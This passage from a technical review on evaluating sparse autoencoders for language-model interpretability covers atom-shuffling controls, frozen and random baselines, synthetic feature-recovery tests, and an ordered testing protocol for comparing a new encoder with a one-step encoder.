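Chanin also tested the measures on published SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In one test, he shuffled an SAE's atoms so that each latent was paired with the wrong atom. In another, he scored the same SAE five times to find how far apart two SAEs' scores must be to exceed the noise of a single evaluation.

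| Measure | Correlation with MCC, synthetic data | Gemma SAE | Same SAE, atoms shuffled | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, standard suite, 5 latents | 0.48 to 0.87 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, sae-probes suite, 5 latents | Not tested | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | Needs real text | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | Needs a real model | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.004 |
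| SCR, 10 latents | 0.65 | 0.208 | −0.002 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 latents | −0.03 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.039 |

Shuffling the atoms did not change the scores on sparse probing or automated interpretation, because both use only the codes. A better score on either is therefore not direct evidence that the atoms are better. Shuffling did sharply lower the score on RAVEL, which edits the model's activations through the atoms.

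Chanin recommends avoiding SCR and TPP, which weakens two earlier results: AbsTopK's lead on SCR in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, and the low SCR score of the five-step encoder that Nelson and colleagues trained. He found that the most reliable measure was sae-probes, which has 113 datasets where the standard suite has five. With one latent, the smallest difference that sae-probes can reliably detect is 0.004, compared with 0.035 for the standard suite. A lead of 0.015, the size of BeFOND's on Gemma 2 2B, would be clear on sae-probes but within the noise on the standard suite.

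### Frozen and random baselines

A high score is also less impressive if an SAE with random parts can reach it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs under three restrictions. With a frozen decoder, the SAE keeps its random initial atoms. With a soft-frozen decoder, each atom can move as long as its cosine similarity with its initial direction stays at 0.8 or more. With a frozen encoder, the SAE keeps its random encoder rows and learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

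The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

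The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 on automated interpretation, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. The soft-frozen decoder also did about as well as a fully trained ReLU SAE on the language model's loss.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, and that current measures are not enough to confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The evidence supports the second conclusion well, but "match" overstates the first. No single baseline comes close to the trained SAEs on every measure. Across two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing, and 20 of 30 for RAVEL.

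The soft-frozen atoms are also not fully random. An atom with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature orthogonal to that direction, while a random atom in 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a good deal about the features, so the fully frozen decoder is the cleaner control.

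In a separate test with known features, Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active per input, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and BatchTopK had a close match for only 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, mostly the common ones.

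TopK had also learned good atoms in the smaller tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, but its advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where the frozen TopK baselines were again competitive with the trained SAE. Stability would not have predicted TopK's success either, since Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less stable than ReLU SAEs at the same sparsity.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained these four architectures on the *SynthSAEBench* data. TopK again recovered the features best. Matryoshka was the worst, although it had ranked first for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. The two groups used different training settings, and Korznikov and colleagues did not require one-to-one matching when they scored recovery. A ranking from synthetic data is therefore convincing only if the researchers tuned every architecture with similar care.

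### An ordered test for a new encoder

These results suggest a sequence of tests for comparing a new encoder with a one-step encoder. The early tests are easy or rule out simple explanations, and the later ones take more work.

1. Match L0 and training compute. With a higher L0, latents detect more of the true features but also activate wrongly more often, so SAEs with different L0s are not comparable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjust the sparsity penalty during training to keep L0 on target. An encoder with more steps uses more computation per token, so the one-step SAE should get the same total, once as extra tokens and once as extra latents. If either removes the new SAE's lead, a better-trained or larger dictionary was probably enough. If the lead survives both, that is provisional evidence for the encoder, although the new SAE may still have better atoms.

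2. Run frozen-dictionary inference on both dictionaries, with the same solver and L0. Suppose the one-step SAE has an error of 0.20 and the new SAE 0.15, while the solver gets 0.16 on the old dictionary and 0.14 on the new one. The solver's improvement of 0.02 counts for the dictionary. The other 0.03 counts for the encoder, whose distance from the solver fell from 0.04 to 0.01. A dictionary can also serve as the starting point for dictionary learning with a solver. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried this and found that only the TopK SAE's dictionary gave a clear head start.

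3. Test on data with known features. A higher MCC for the atoms counts for the dictionary. A higher F1 with the same MCC counts for the encoder. If the variance explained rises while MCC and F1 fall, the encoder is probably fitting overlaps, as matching pursuit did. Repeating the test with fewer dimensions makes this easier to see. Supervised probes should be part of the test, because a feature that a probe detects well but a one-step latent misses does not need an encoder with more steps.

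4. Add frozen baselines by training both encoders on the same random atoms. If the new encoder leads by as much with random atoms as with learned ones, the lead counts for the encoder's flexibility and not for the dictionary. If the lead appears only with learned atoms, better atoms are the likelier explanation. Korznikov and colleagues recommend drawing the random atoms from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations, and judging each measure separately. Freezing the atoms of a matching pursuit SAE leaves almost nothing to train.

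5. Repeat over at least three training seeds. Chanin compared four similar Matryoshka SAEs and found that, on single-latent probing with the standard suite, each of three seeds picked a different winner. The runs can also show where instability comes from. If their atoms match but their codes differ, the encoder is the likely cause. If their atoms differ, as they did for the five-step encoder on Pythia-160M and DINOv2, the dictionary is. It is worth checking whether the unmatched atoms span the same subspace, since that kind of disagreement may do little harm.

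6. Probe and intervene on a real model. The most useful measures are sae-probes, RAVEL, the absorption rate and the language model's loss. A gain on sae-probes counts for the codes, and running the solver on both dictionaries shows whether the new atoms contributed to it. The same check works for RAVEL: a gain that remains when both SAEs use solver codes counts for the dictionary, and one that disappears counts for the encoder. Sun and colleagues' better interventions on Pythia-160M came from changing only the inference, so they count for the encoder. With absorption, the solver may turn a missing general latent back on, in which case the encoder was at fault. If the latent stays off, a more specific atom has probably absorbed the general feature, and better inference on that dictionary will not bring it back.
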